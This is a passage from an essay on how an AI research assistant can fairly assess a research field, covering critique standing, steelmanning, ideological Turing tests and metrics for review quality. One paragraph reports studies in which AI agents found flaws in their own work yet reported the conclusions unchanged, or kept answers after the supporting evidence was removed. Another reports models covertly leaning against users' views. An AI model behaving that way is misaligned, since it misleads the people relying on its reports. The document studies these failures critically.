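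### The standing of a critique

A critique's standing is the current state of the argument over it, which depends on what happened after the critique appeared. Each standing should affect the verdict on the field differently.

| Standing | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered | Sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler probes on classification tasks | Counts in full, according to the strength of its evidence |
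| Answered | AxBench's low steering score showed the limit of what sparse autoencoders can do | No longer counts, to the extent that the reply covers it |
| Accepted and acted on | The foundation's hypothetical tool promised too much, so most of the field narrowed its claims | Counts against the older claims but not the current ones |
| Disputed | Individual neurons are clear enough to study without sparse autoencoders | Makes the verdict less certain and points to a useful experiment |

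Replies to a paper may answer some of its criticisms and not others. The replies to AxBench, for example, answered much of its case against steering with sparse autoencoders, but not its finding that prompting works better. The assistant should therefore separate a paper's objections before sorting them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tests this skill with Rebuttal Bench, in which a model reads reviewers' comments and the authors' reply, then labels each concern as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. Some of the replies are fluent but offer a weaker experiment than the one the reviewer asked for.

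The instructions for Rebuttal Bench also tell the model not to treat a reviewer's declared satisfaction as proof that the authors answered the concern. This is sensible because a reviewer who raises a score may simply have given way. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that replies backed by evidence could help raise reviewers' scores and that evasive ones generally did not, but replies that merely agreed or disagreed could help too.

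Another set of labels, in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), records whether a reply answered, conceded, partly addressed or dropped each demand, but deliberately not who is right. An assistant needs to judge both, because a reply can address an objection in detail and still be wrong.

If researchers accept a critique but don't change their work, the critique should count at least as heavily as an unanswered one, because both sides now agree that it is correct. A critique may be unanswered simply because it is new. The main replies to AxBench took 4 and 16 months, so three weeks without a reply is little evidence that the field has no answer. Two years of silence from people who clearly know about the objection is a worse sign.

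Sorting the critiques won't help if the assistant ignores the result. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs in which AI agents carried out research projects. In 60.8% of them, the agent left contradictory evidence unaddressed. In 82.5%, it found a serious flaw when reviewing its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in data analysis. When the researchers removed the evidence behind the correct answers, Claude agents noticed the loss but kept their old answers often enough to retain 77% of the benchmark's credit.

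An assistant could treat a critique in the same way, noting that someone has refuted it but still letting it lower the verdict. Fei and colleagues point out that the surrounding software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. For judgements of a field, the software could require each objection in the conclusion to match an entry in the record of critiques, and return the report if the entry is marked "answered" but the conclusion doesn't mention the reply. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) gives another reason to check the final text, because summaries of several news articles leaned towards whichever article the model read first.

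### What insiders leave out

Careful weighing can't make up for criticism that nobody in the field has published. Insiders who depend on their field's funding risk less by asking for larger samples or better baselines than by questioning whether the work is worth doing. When they criticise something basic, they may be promoting their own alternative. That doesn't make them wrong, but the assistant should check whether that alternative has passed the tests that the existing method failed.

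Honest insiders also have blind spots. People usually join a field because they find its central assumption plausible, and then spend their time on questions that arise within it. For years, researchers argued over how to train sparse autoencoders and choose features while largely taking for granted that neurons are too tangled to read directly, a premise Cammarata now disputes. Whether or not he is right, an assistant that had collected only the earlier self-critiques would have learned little about whether the features were needed, even though it would have learned a lot about how to select them.

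The assistant also needs to search separately for outside criticism. After listing the self-critiques, it can write down the assumptions that none of them addresses, then look for objections in neighbouring fields and among people who tried the method and gave it up. Statisticians may notice a faulty test that everyone in a small field uses, and engineers may know that a cheaper tool already does the job. The assistant can add its own objections if it labels them as such and first checks whether the field has dealt with them.

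Outside critics make mistakes too, often by attacking a position the field has already abandoned. The assistant should search for replies to their objections and sort the objections by standing, as it does with insiders' critiques. But it should not assume an outside objection is weak because insiders have ignored it. If Potts is right that researchers took the problems with sparse autoencoders seriously only when influential insiders raised them, a field's silence may reflect who made the objection more than how good it was.

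## Stating a field's position fairly

An assistant can weigh every objection correctly and still misjudge a field if it has misstated what the field claims. It therefore needs to write down the field's current position before criticising it. Standards for doing this well come mostly from philosophy and political argument.

### Charity, Rapoport's rules and Caplan's test

Under the principle of charity, a critic should choose the most reasonable reading of an ambiguous passage. If a paper's abstract describes finding "the model's concepts" but its methods section uses the phrase "candidate concepts", a charitable critic takes the second phrase as the claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a passage reproduced by Farnam Street, argues that critics need this rule because they enjoy hunting for hidden contradictions, which tempts them to read uncharitably. He adds that the easy targets they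 find this way are usually irrelevant to the real issues.

Dennett's remedy is a list of rules that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and which The Marginalian (2014) reprints. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Restate your target's position so clearly and fairly that the target wishes they had put it that way.
2. List the points on which you agree, especially any that are not widely accepted.
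3. Mention anything you have learned from the target.
4. Only then begin to criticise.

LSE's *Fair comment in academia* (2017) recommends Rapoport's rules to academics, and notes that Dennett reconstructed them from memory because Rapoport never wrote them down. An assistant could easily turn the second and third rules, which call for listing points of agreement and saying what one has learned from the other side, into empty compliments. The order of the rules is more useful. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if it restates the position first, the restatement will be in its context when it writes the criticism. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the criticism fairer.

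The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard in a post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan replied that this could be tested with an ideological Turing test, in which a critic tries to pass for a believer, much as a computer tries to pass for a person in the original test. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan added that the test should compare people in the same field, since an economist's ignorance of philosophy proves little.

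A libertarian writer at The Volokh Conspiracy tried a version of the test by writing liberal arguments, and more readers thought the attempt failed than succeeded. The writer thought this was partly because readers knew who had written the arguments and were on their guard. Another suggested reason was that the arguments lacked aggressive rhetoric against the other side, so a critic may fail the test by being more polite than real believers are.

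Caplan thought that passing the ideological Turing test was a sign of objectivity and wisdom. That may be true of people, since someone who can state an opponent's view has probably listened to it. But a language model can imitate a view without having weighed it, so its ability to state a field's position is much weaker evidence of good judgement.

### Faithful statements and steelmen

A statement of a field's position is faithful if the field's researchers would endorse it. They might not endorse a steelman, which is the strongest case a critic can build for the position. Rapoport's first rule, which asks critics to restate a position so well that its holder thanks them, blurs this distinction because the holder might be grateful for an argument that had never occurred to them.

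Suppose researchers in the foundation's hypothetical field now say this:

> The tool suggests what a model may be representing. We check each suggestion by other methods, and we no longer claim that the tool beats simpler classifiers.

An assistant that wants to be generous writes this instead:

> Because the tool needs no labelled examples, it could warn developers of dangerous concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

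This is a better reason to fund the field, but nobody in the field has promised it. If the assistant then objects that the tool has never caught an unforeseen danger, its steelman misrepresents the researchers' position, because it faults them for breaking a promise the assistant made for them. If the assistant accepts the argument and recommends a grant, the foundation will pay for an early warning system that no one is building.

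Several writers have objected to steelmanning. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) calls it "impractical and unethical" as a practice in debate and criticism. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger calls it a useful skill for special occasions but opposes making it a standard part of arguments. He prefers critics to be able to pass Caplan's test. The example above illustrates the objection in the title of another post, *Steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning*.

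*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* reverses Bensinger's ranking. A commenter on Bensinger's post gives the best reason to do this when one paper criticises another. Readers of such a paper mainly want to know which conclusions are correct, and the critic should notice if a bad argument is close to a good one. This applies to the foundation too. It would be foolish to reject a useful tool because its inventors had defended it badly.

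The dispute is partly about purpose. Someone who wants to know what the field believes needs a faithful statement of its position, while someone who wants to know whether the field's work is worth doing may also need a steelman. A report for a funder should give the faithful statement first and then the steelman, with separate labels. The assistant should support the faithful statement with recent sources from the field. It should present the steelman as the assistant's own argument and say whether anyone is working on what the steelman describes. Objections to the field's claims should appear only with the faithful statement.

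### How developers test even-handedness

No published study appears to have tested whether members of a group can identify a language model writing as one of them. The closest tests use other models to grade answers to political questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says Claude should aim to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The accompanying evaluation measures something easier, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposing sides, such as requests for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one defending the Republican alternative.

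The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares both answers and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed when the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The conditions differed because some models ran with their developer's standing instructions and others without.

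The grader separately recorded refusals and mentions of the opposing view. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of answers, the highest share. This may be a fault in a persuasive essay, because a believer writing to persuade doesn't always concede points.

As graders, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of sampled pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but ignored the request, for example by remarking that the issue was complex.

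Newer models score close to the top of the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny political stories and for help in convincing the user of a position. This is progress in treating two sides alike, but two equally shallow answers would also pass, and the test doesn't require that Democrats or Republicans recognise their own views in the answers.

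OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving personal political opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The worst averages were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, and even OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero.

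One-sided coverage is the fault most relevant to reports on research. It was one of the three most common faults in OpenAI's evaluation, along with personal opinions and emotional escalation. OpenAI left out web search because it involves separate systems for choosing sources. This is a large omission for a research assistant, because most of what it reports about a field comes from the pages it retrieves.

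### Arguing a side and giving advice

A model that can state a view well may still judge it unfairly. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advising or Convincing?* with six models and 220 contested questions, on subjects from public policy to software engineering. They made each model choose a side, then asked it in fresh conversations to argue for each side and to advise users who leaned one way or the other.

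Two AI judges scored each response from −4 to +4. Pradhan and colleagues set the signs so that positive scores favoured the side the model had chosen. If s₁ is the score when the prompt favours the model's side and s₂ the score when it favours the other, then

m = (s₁ + s₂) / 2 and d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2,

where m measures the pull of the model's own view and d measures how far the response follows the prompt. A model that scores +3 and +1 has m = 2 and d = 1, so it favours its own side whatever the user thinks. A perfect advocate scores +4 and −4, which gives m = 0 and d = 4.

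All six models were close to perfect advocates when asked to argue a side, with an average d of 3.87 and an m near zero. They behaved very differently when the question came from a user who was thinking it through. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. In hypothetical cases from all subjects, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they had chosen the other side, and in 16% when they agreed with the user. They disclosed that they had a view of their own in only 15% of the critical replies.

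An assistant could therefore state a field's position very well and still lean against the field in its recommendation without admitting it. The models were most neutral on public policy, so political tests may make them look fairer than they would be on technical questions. To check for this, the foundation can ask for the verdict in two separate conversations, hinting in one that it favours the field and in the other that it doesn't, and then calculate m and d itself.

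In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models from 2024 and 2025 debated 145 moral and other subjective questions. They persuaded the judge more often when they defended the side they had chosen beforehand as their own view. Yet when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Arguments for the more persuasive side can evidently be rated lower, and neither persuasiveness nor rated quality measures whether a believer would accept an argument as their own.

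### Losing the qualifications

Models also tend to exaggerate moderate views. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to write arguments expressing assigned stances on debate propositions, using a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A fresh copy of the same model then read each argument and tried to identify the assigned stance. Over 112 propositions, no model succeeded more than 70% of the time.

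| Original stance | Recovered by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

The scale explains some of the loss, since a short argument for a mild opinion can read like an argument for a strong one. But most research claims are mild opinions, and "this may help with debugging small models" should not reach the foundation as "this makes models transparent". Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and letting it reason for longer raised its overall rate from 59.3% to 77.5%. A simpler precaution is to write the limits into the statement by naming the models, the tasks and the researchers' degree of confidence.

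The assistant should also state a field's position in the field's own terms and keep its own terms for the criticism. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), changing only the contested terms in a political question reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. If an assistant writes that Google DeepMind "abandoned" fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, when the team had only deprioritised it, the assistant has changed the claim, and its word choice may then influence its verdict.

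### Why research is harder than politics

Paired prompts depend on two sides that mirror each other, and a research field usually has no such opposite. The foundation could ask for the best cases for and against funding sparse autoencoders, but the two answers should be equally strong only if the evidence is balanced. Simpler probes did better at detecting harmful requests, so an assistant that gave both sides equal support on that question would be misleading.

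Political positions also change slowly enough for a test to last several years, but sparse autoencoder researchers would have signed quite different statements in June 2024, April 2025 and December 2026. A test of whether an assistant can state a field's view has to use statements that researchers wrote at about the same time as the assistant wrote its own, and the result soon goes out of date.

Political parties are also far more familiar than a small alignment agenda. In a study described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, half of them pretending. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and did no better than chance at spotting the fakes, even for their own party. The write-up suggests that everyone hears about both parties all the time. A small alignment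 agenda's position may be recorded in only a few dozen documents, so a model's success with political parties is weak evidence of how it would do with the agenda.

Any adult who supports a political party can judge a political statement, but there may be only 30 or 40 people who can tell an accurate account of a research agenda from a plausible one. Replacing them with a model is risky, because when the researchers gave GPT-4 the reader's task in 2024, it mistook even more of the fakes for genuine statements than people did.

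### An ideological Turing test for a research field

In a field of 40 researchers, a test could begin with eight of them each writing a statement of the field's position in up to 400 words. The assistant would write eight more after its usual search, and all the writers would work in the same week. Twelve other researchers would then read all 16 statements without knowing who wrote which, and mark each as a colleague's or the assistant's.

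The questions have to be harder than "why do you believe in this?", because a short general statement is easy to fake. Each writer should say what the field's researchers now claim, what their best evidence is, which objection they take most seriously, and what they have stopped claiming. An assistant that knew only the founding papers would struggle with the last two. Judges could also ask the writers follow-up questions, as in Caplan's chat room. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) uses a related format, in which people defend the opposing view in a debate.

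Style could reveal which statement is the assistant's even if its content were perfect. Asking everyone to write short numbered claims in plain language would make this less likely. Having a model rewrite the researchers' statements to match would not be a good solution, because it might remove their caveats.

With 12 judges and 16 statements, the test produces 192 judgements. If these were independent, a result of 50% correct would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. But judges who read the same statement tend to make the same mistakes. If each statement has k readers and their judgements have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of judgements is

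n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 192 / (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 91,

taking ρ as 0.1 for illustration. The margin is then about 10 points, so judges who guessed right half the time might really be able to spot the assistant 60% of the time. More judges would not solve this. With only 16 statements, the margin would stay near 8 points however many people read them. More statements would help, but the test already occupies half the field.

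It would be more useful to ask the same people which claims in a statement they would refuse to sign. Researchers disagree with each other too, so the judges would also mark statements written by their colleagues, as a baseline. If they would sign 85% of their colleagues' claims and 70% of the assistant's, the assistant has fallen short by 15 points, and the rejected claims show where. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) used a similar comparison in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 1,200 people in Britain for reasons on both sides of three divisive topics, and a writer passed if opponents agreed with the writer's version of their case at least as much as with the case made by their own side.

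Disagreement between the two measures can be informative. A steelman might get many signatures but be easy to spot because no colleague argues that way. A vague statement might also get signatures because it contains almost nothing to object to. To catch vague statements, the organisers could check whether an outsider can use each statement to answer specific questions about what the field claims, such as whether the tool has worked on large models.

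A pass would show that the assistant can describe the field's current position as its researchers do, but not that the position is correct or that the assistant will judge it fairly afterwards. The result would apply only to that field at that date, and only to an assistant with the same search tools.

An agenda with a dozen researchers can't supply 20 participants, so the foundation could instead send the assistant's statement to three or four of them and ask them to cross out any claim they don't endorse. They may be tempted to improve their position while correcting the statement, so the assistant should ask for a published source for each change and label any claim that is new.

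## Measuring whether a critique is fair

To know whether an assistant searches, weighs and restates well, a developer needs a way to score its reports. Researchers have built several measures for reviews of single papers. None covers a whole field, but a measure for fields can borrow from most of them.

### Checking whether an objection is true

The closest existing measure comes from *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which defines a point in a review as misinformed if it is a question the paper already answers, or a claimed weakness that is incorrect or rests on an incorrect premise. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours labelling 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They judged 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions to be misinformed.

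The students often disagreed about weaknesses that mixed true and false premises, or that relied on a false premise the reviewer had left unstated. Ryu and colleagues therefore had a language model split each reasoned weakness into its premises and conclusion. The foundation's hypothetical report could contain this objection: "The tool is a poor investment, because nobody has compared it with a simpler method." Its parts are:

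- Explicit premise: nobody has compared the tool with a simpler method.
- Implicit premise: a tool that nobody has compared with a simpler method is a poor investment.
- Conclusion: the tool is a poor investment.

The reconstruction then goes through two checks. For the logic check, the model translates the premises and conclusion into formal logic, and a program called a SAT solver tests whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If so, a premise is missing. For the faithfulness check, the model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they still express what the reviewer wrote. A version that concluded "the tool is useless" would fail, since the reviewer made a weaker claim. The model tries again after each failure, up to ten times. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every reconstruction passed the logic check, and the annotators rated the reconstructions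 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on average.

People or models then rate each premise from 1 to 5 for truth. In the strict version of the score, an argument counts as misinformed if any premise is false. The example's explicit premise is false because insiders had published the comparison, so it fails this test.

Ryu and colleagues tested whether eight models from 2024 and 2025 could do the rating. They measured agreement with the annotators by the chance-corrected statistic kappa:

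κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. Imagine 100 objections, of which an expert and a model each flag 15 as misinformed, with six in common. They agree on those six and on the 76 that neither flags, which makes 82%. Chance alone would give 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.29. An agreement of 82% sounds good, but the model has missed nine of the 15 misinformed objections and wrongly flagged nine others. *ReviewScore* uses a weighted kappa for its five-point scale, in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size, so that rating a premise 1 instead of 5 is 16 times as bad as rating it 4.

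Seven of the eight models had a kappa between 0.30 and 0.38, and Qwen3 had 0.26. The annotators' own median agreement was only 0.49 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, so a model could hardly score near 1. Splitting arguments into premises raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa from 0.12 to 0.40. The annotators' labels also changed between the two versions, so some of the gain may come from asking a clearer question. Showing Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies raised its kappa on arguments from 0.27 to 0.34 but did not help with questions.

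A grader with a kappa of 0.3 may get the overall rate of misinformed objections about right, as in the example, where both judges flagged 15, but it is much less reliable about which objections are misinformed. That would be a serious fault if a developer used its verdicts as training rewards.

A stricter way to establish that an objection is false is to require a quotation from the paper that contradicts it. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the model Grok 4.5 check reviewers' claims against 101 papers from the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The model could call a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper and software confirmed that the words were there. It could uphold a criticism only if the reviewer had said that something was missing and at least three search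 terms had failed to find it. Of 5,527 claims that could be checked against the papers, the model refuted 18.2% and upheld 34.1%. The rest were partly right, unclear or impossible to settle from the text. In a test with planted criticisms, the model gave the right verdict in 48 of 50 cases.

The 18.2% may be too high because Liu and colleagues had only the final versions of the papers. Of the refuted criticisms, 89.1% were about something missing. Some authors may have added the missing citation or experiment because a reviewer asked for it, in which case the check counts a successful criticism as false. A measure for fields has the same problem on a larger scale, since a good self-critique often leads researchers to fill the gap it pointed out. The scorer therefore needs the date of each critique and response.

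When a critique covers a field instead of one paper, upholding it also becomes harder than refuting it. One quotation can refute "nobody has compared the tool with a simpler method", but upholding that claim would mean searching a whole literature, and three search terms would be far too few. Even then, a quotation proves only that someone wrote that they made the comparison, and they may have made it badly.

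A critique can be unfair even if what it states is true. For example, the objection that the *founding papers* never compared the tool with a simpler method has a true explicit premise, so it could not be refuted using the quotation rule, but it is still a weak-man argument.

### Faults that a truth check misses

In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) sort defective reviews into six types: those that misread the paper, overlook evidence in it, make unsupported claims, apply double standards, are hostile, or offer no way to improve. They had four language models write 1,800 reviews of 50 ICLR papers. For every paper, each model wrote three reviews as a competent reviewer and six as a reviewer with one of these faults. Eighteen experts then labelled the reviews without treating the assigned fault as the correct label.

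One detector of defective reviews sends parts of each review to separate tools, such as one that checks facts and one that looks for bias and tone, and a small trained model combines the findings. On 90 test reviews, it correctly classified 90% as defective or sound, compared with the 69% it would have scored by calling every review sound. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. It was much worse at identifying the type of defect, with an F1 of 0.48 over all labels.

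Removing the bias and tone tool reduced the F1 for detecting defects by 0.14, while removing the fact-checking tool reduced it by 0.08. This is a poor sign for judging reports on fields, because an unfair report can be polite. The 0.13 drop from switching off outside literature searches is hard to interpret, because the system searched only about once in every 20 to 25 reviews. That is four or five searches in the whole test, but about eight more reviews were misjudged without them, so the missing searches can't explain the entire drop. The personas also limit the test, since a model told to misread figures may do it more obviously than one that makes a mistake.

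Reviewers can also differ in what they criticise. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR papers with reviews by Gemma 3 27B. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses that people raised in a paper were higher-level ones, concerning its concepts, framing or significance, compared with 37.9% of the model's. The model's reviews focused more on procedure and more often spelled out their reasoning. Prompting the model for expert concerns mostly made its criticism look more expert. On a sample of 600 papers, the prompt raised the share of higher-level criticism only from 37.7% to 40.6%, but it raised the score for argument depth, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.77 to 2.96, far above the human score of 1.58.

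A profile like this could show that a report on a field covers sample sizes and baselines at length but never addresses whether the field's central assumption holds, though it can't show whether any of the objections is correct. Human reviewers aren't an ideal to copy, so a report whose profile differs from theirs deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily flawed.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether it came with enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers raised more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated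 human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. One of the AI reviewers' most common weaknesses was a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions, which matters more when the subject is a small research field.

None of these studies measures whether a criticism is new. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, comes closer by measuring how often two reviewers of the same paper raise the same problem, dividing the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. In those two years, pairs of reviews that a detector attributed to language models overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than other pairs for the same paper. A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12.

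Two reviewers who work separately can't be expected to credit each other when they make the same criticism, but an assistant that repeats an old critique of a field could have found that critique and its replies. Gusev's method of matching criticisms can still be reused, with the field's published self-critiques in place of the second review.

### Four quantities for a field

A fair report on a field should find the field's self-critiques, avoid treating settled objections as open, reason from true premises, and give credit. Each requirement gives a grader something to count.

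1. **Coverage** is the share of known self-critiques that the report mentions, whether or not it agrees with them.
2. **Staleness** is the share of the report's objections that the field had already answered, or had already acted on, and that the report nevertheless presents as open. Lower is better.
3. **Premise truth** is the share of true premises among all those behind the report's objections, including the implicit ones.
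4. **Credit** is the share of borrowed objections that the report attributes to the people who published them.

An objection counts as borrowed if an insider had published it by the date of the test, even if the assistant thought of it independently. Nobody can reliably tell where a model got an idea, and the reader needs the source anyway to find the replies. An objection doesn't count as stale if the report that raises it also says it has been answered.

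In an invented example, insiders in the foundation's field list 12 self-critiques. The assistant's report makes eight objections, of which six match critiques on the list and two are its own. The report also correctly notes that a later paper answered a seventh critique on the list.

| Quantity | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 7 of 12 self-critiques | 58% |
| Staleness (lower is better) | 3 of 8 objections | 38% |
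| Premise truth | 27 of 30 premises | 90% |
| Credit | 2 of 6 borrowed objections | 33% |

The report looks good when judged by its individual premises, but less so when judged by whole objections. Its three false premises fall in two of the eight objections, so only six (75%) rest entirely on true premises. Only one of the three stale objections contains a false premise. The other two would pass a truth check because they accurately describe what the founding papers lacked.

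The scores also differ in how much they matter to the foundation. The assistant could fix the credit score by adding four references without changing its recommendation, but correcting the three stale objections could reverse it.

It is better to keep the four numbers separate and set a minimum for each, because an average can favor a report that leaves out most of the field's self-critiques. With staleness reversed so that higher is better, the report averages 61%. Another report that makes a single objection, which is borrowed, credited, unanswered and true, covers only one of the 12 self-critiques, or 8%, but averages 77% because it scores perfectly on the other three measures. A geometric mean gives very low scores more weight and puts the fuller report ahead, but only by 58% to 54%.

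A single report is also too little evidence to judge an assistant. If the assistant finds seven of 12 critiques, the 95% interval for its coverage is about 32% to 81%. With 12 critiques from each of 30 fields, the margin of error would shrink to about 5 percentage points, or 7 if results within a field had a correlation of 0.1.

### Building the test set

The organisers first fix a date, say 31 October 2026, and score every report by what the field had published by then. Without a fixed date, the correct answers would change during the test. An objection that was open in October might have a convincing reply in November.

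Next, the organisers need disputes that the model can't recall from its training data. If that data ends in January 2026, the useful critiques are those from February to October. This nine-month window favours critiques that drew quick replies. The two main replies to AxBench took four and 16 months, so requiring both the critique and the reply to fall within nine months would have excluded the later one. The organisers can also include older critiques whose first good reply appeared after the training cutoff. These are especially useful because a model that relies on memory could repeat the objection but not the reply.

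Developers' stated cutoffs may be wrong, so the organisers should check them. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of judgement about future research, used only model versions with stated cutoffs before its own date and audited two models' answers for later knowledge. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten papers from after the date and asked what was in them, and no model recognised any. But a model might fail to recognise a title and still know about the dispute. Running the whole test without a search tool is a more direct check. If the assistant can still describe a recent reply, the organisers should remove that dispute.

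The search tool needs the same date limit as the answer key, and a search engine's date filter can't provide it. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on nearly 400 forecasting questions, using date filters to request only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

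They describe four ways in which this happens, and all of them could affect a test about research disputes:

- Someone updates an old page, as when an author adds a note to a forum post that concedes a critic's point.
- A sidebar on an old page links to newer material, such as a rebuttal.
- The page carries a wrong date.
- A page that covers events up to the present doesn't mention something, which suggests that it never happened.

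El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web with reliable dates. The organisers would have to save posts with their comments, and papers in the version available on the test date. Saving everything afterwards is difficult, so it is best to start collecting before that date.

The assistant must also have no access to the answer key. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that research agents owe part of their high scores to benchmark answers they find on the web, and recommends a closed search environment and strict control of access to test data. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, plan a similar precaution, comparing models with expert evaluations that are not yet published. A test on fields needs the critiques to be public, but the insiders' list of them can stay private.

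To make that list, several insiders separately write down every self-critique they know of, with its date, its target, the replies to it, and its standing on the test date. The insiders should include people from both sides of the main disputes. Public catalogues such as the Shallow Review can supply a first set of entries. Because the lists are independent, the organisers can apply the capture-recapture method described earlier to the overlap between them and estimate how many critiques none of the insiders listed.

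Then they merge the duplicates. Gusev grouped two criticisms only if they described the same problem in the same part of the paper. For critiques of a field, the equivalent is the same problem with the same claim or method. "The tool is no better than a linear probe" and "the tool was never tested on large models" are both about evaluation, but they need different answers. Merging by loose resemblance can also put unrelated criticisms in one group, because the first resembles the second and the second resembles the third. In the checklist study, Liu and colleagues had a model re-examine every group of more than two claims and split any group that covered several issues. Each merged entry should keep all its sources, so that the report gets credit for citing any of the original critics.

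Before scoring real reports, the organisers can test the grader with an empty report and one that an insider wrote with the list at hand. Lin (2026) used this kind of check in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a study of exam marking. The empty answer sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99%.

### When the list is incomplete

Insiders will not remember every published self-critique. In the NeurIPS reviews, Liu and colleagues estimated that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long series of similar reviewers would raise. All of a paper's reviewers together, typically seven or eight people, raise about 31%. The insiders' list should be more complete, because they only have to recall criticism, not invent it. But they will probably forget the obscure critiques first, and those are also the hardest for an assistant to find.

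An incomplete list of self-critiques makes coverage look too high. In the worked example, suppose insiders missed eight self-critiques and the report mentions one of them. Its true coverage is 8 of 20, or 40%, not 58%. The unlisted critique would also pass as the assistant's own idea, so the report would not be penalized for failing to credit it.

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy by scoring an AI reviewer only in categories where a human reviewer of the same paper left a comment. It sorted the comments on 3,900 conference papers into 23 categories and found that all of a paper's reviewers together covered only 9.2 of them on average. AI comments in the uncovered categories had received lower scores simply because there were no human comments to match them with. A test on fields could likewise leave out a topic, such as cost, if insiders listed no critiques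 about it.

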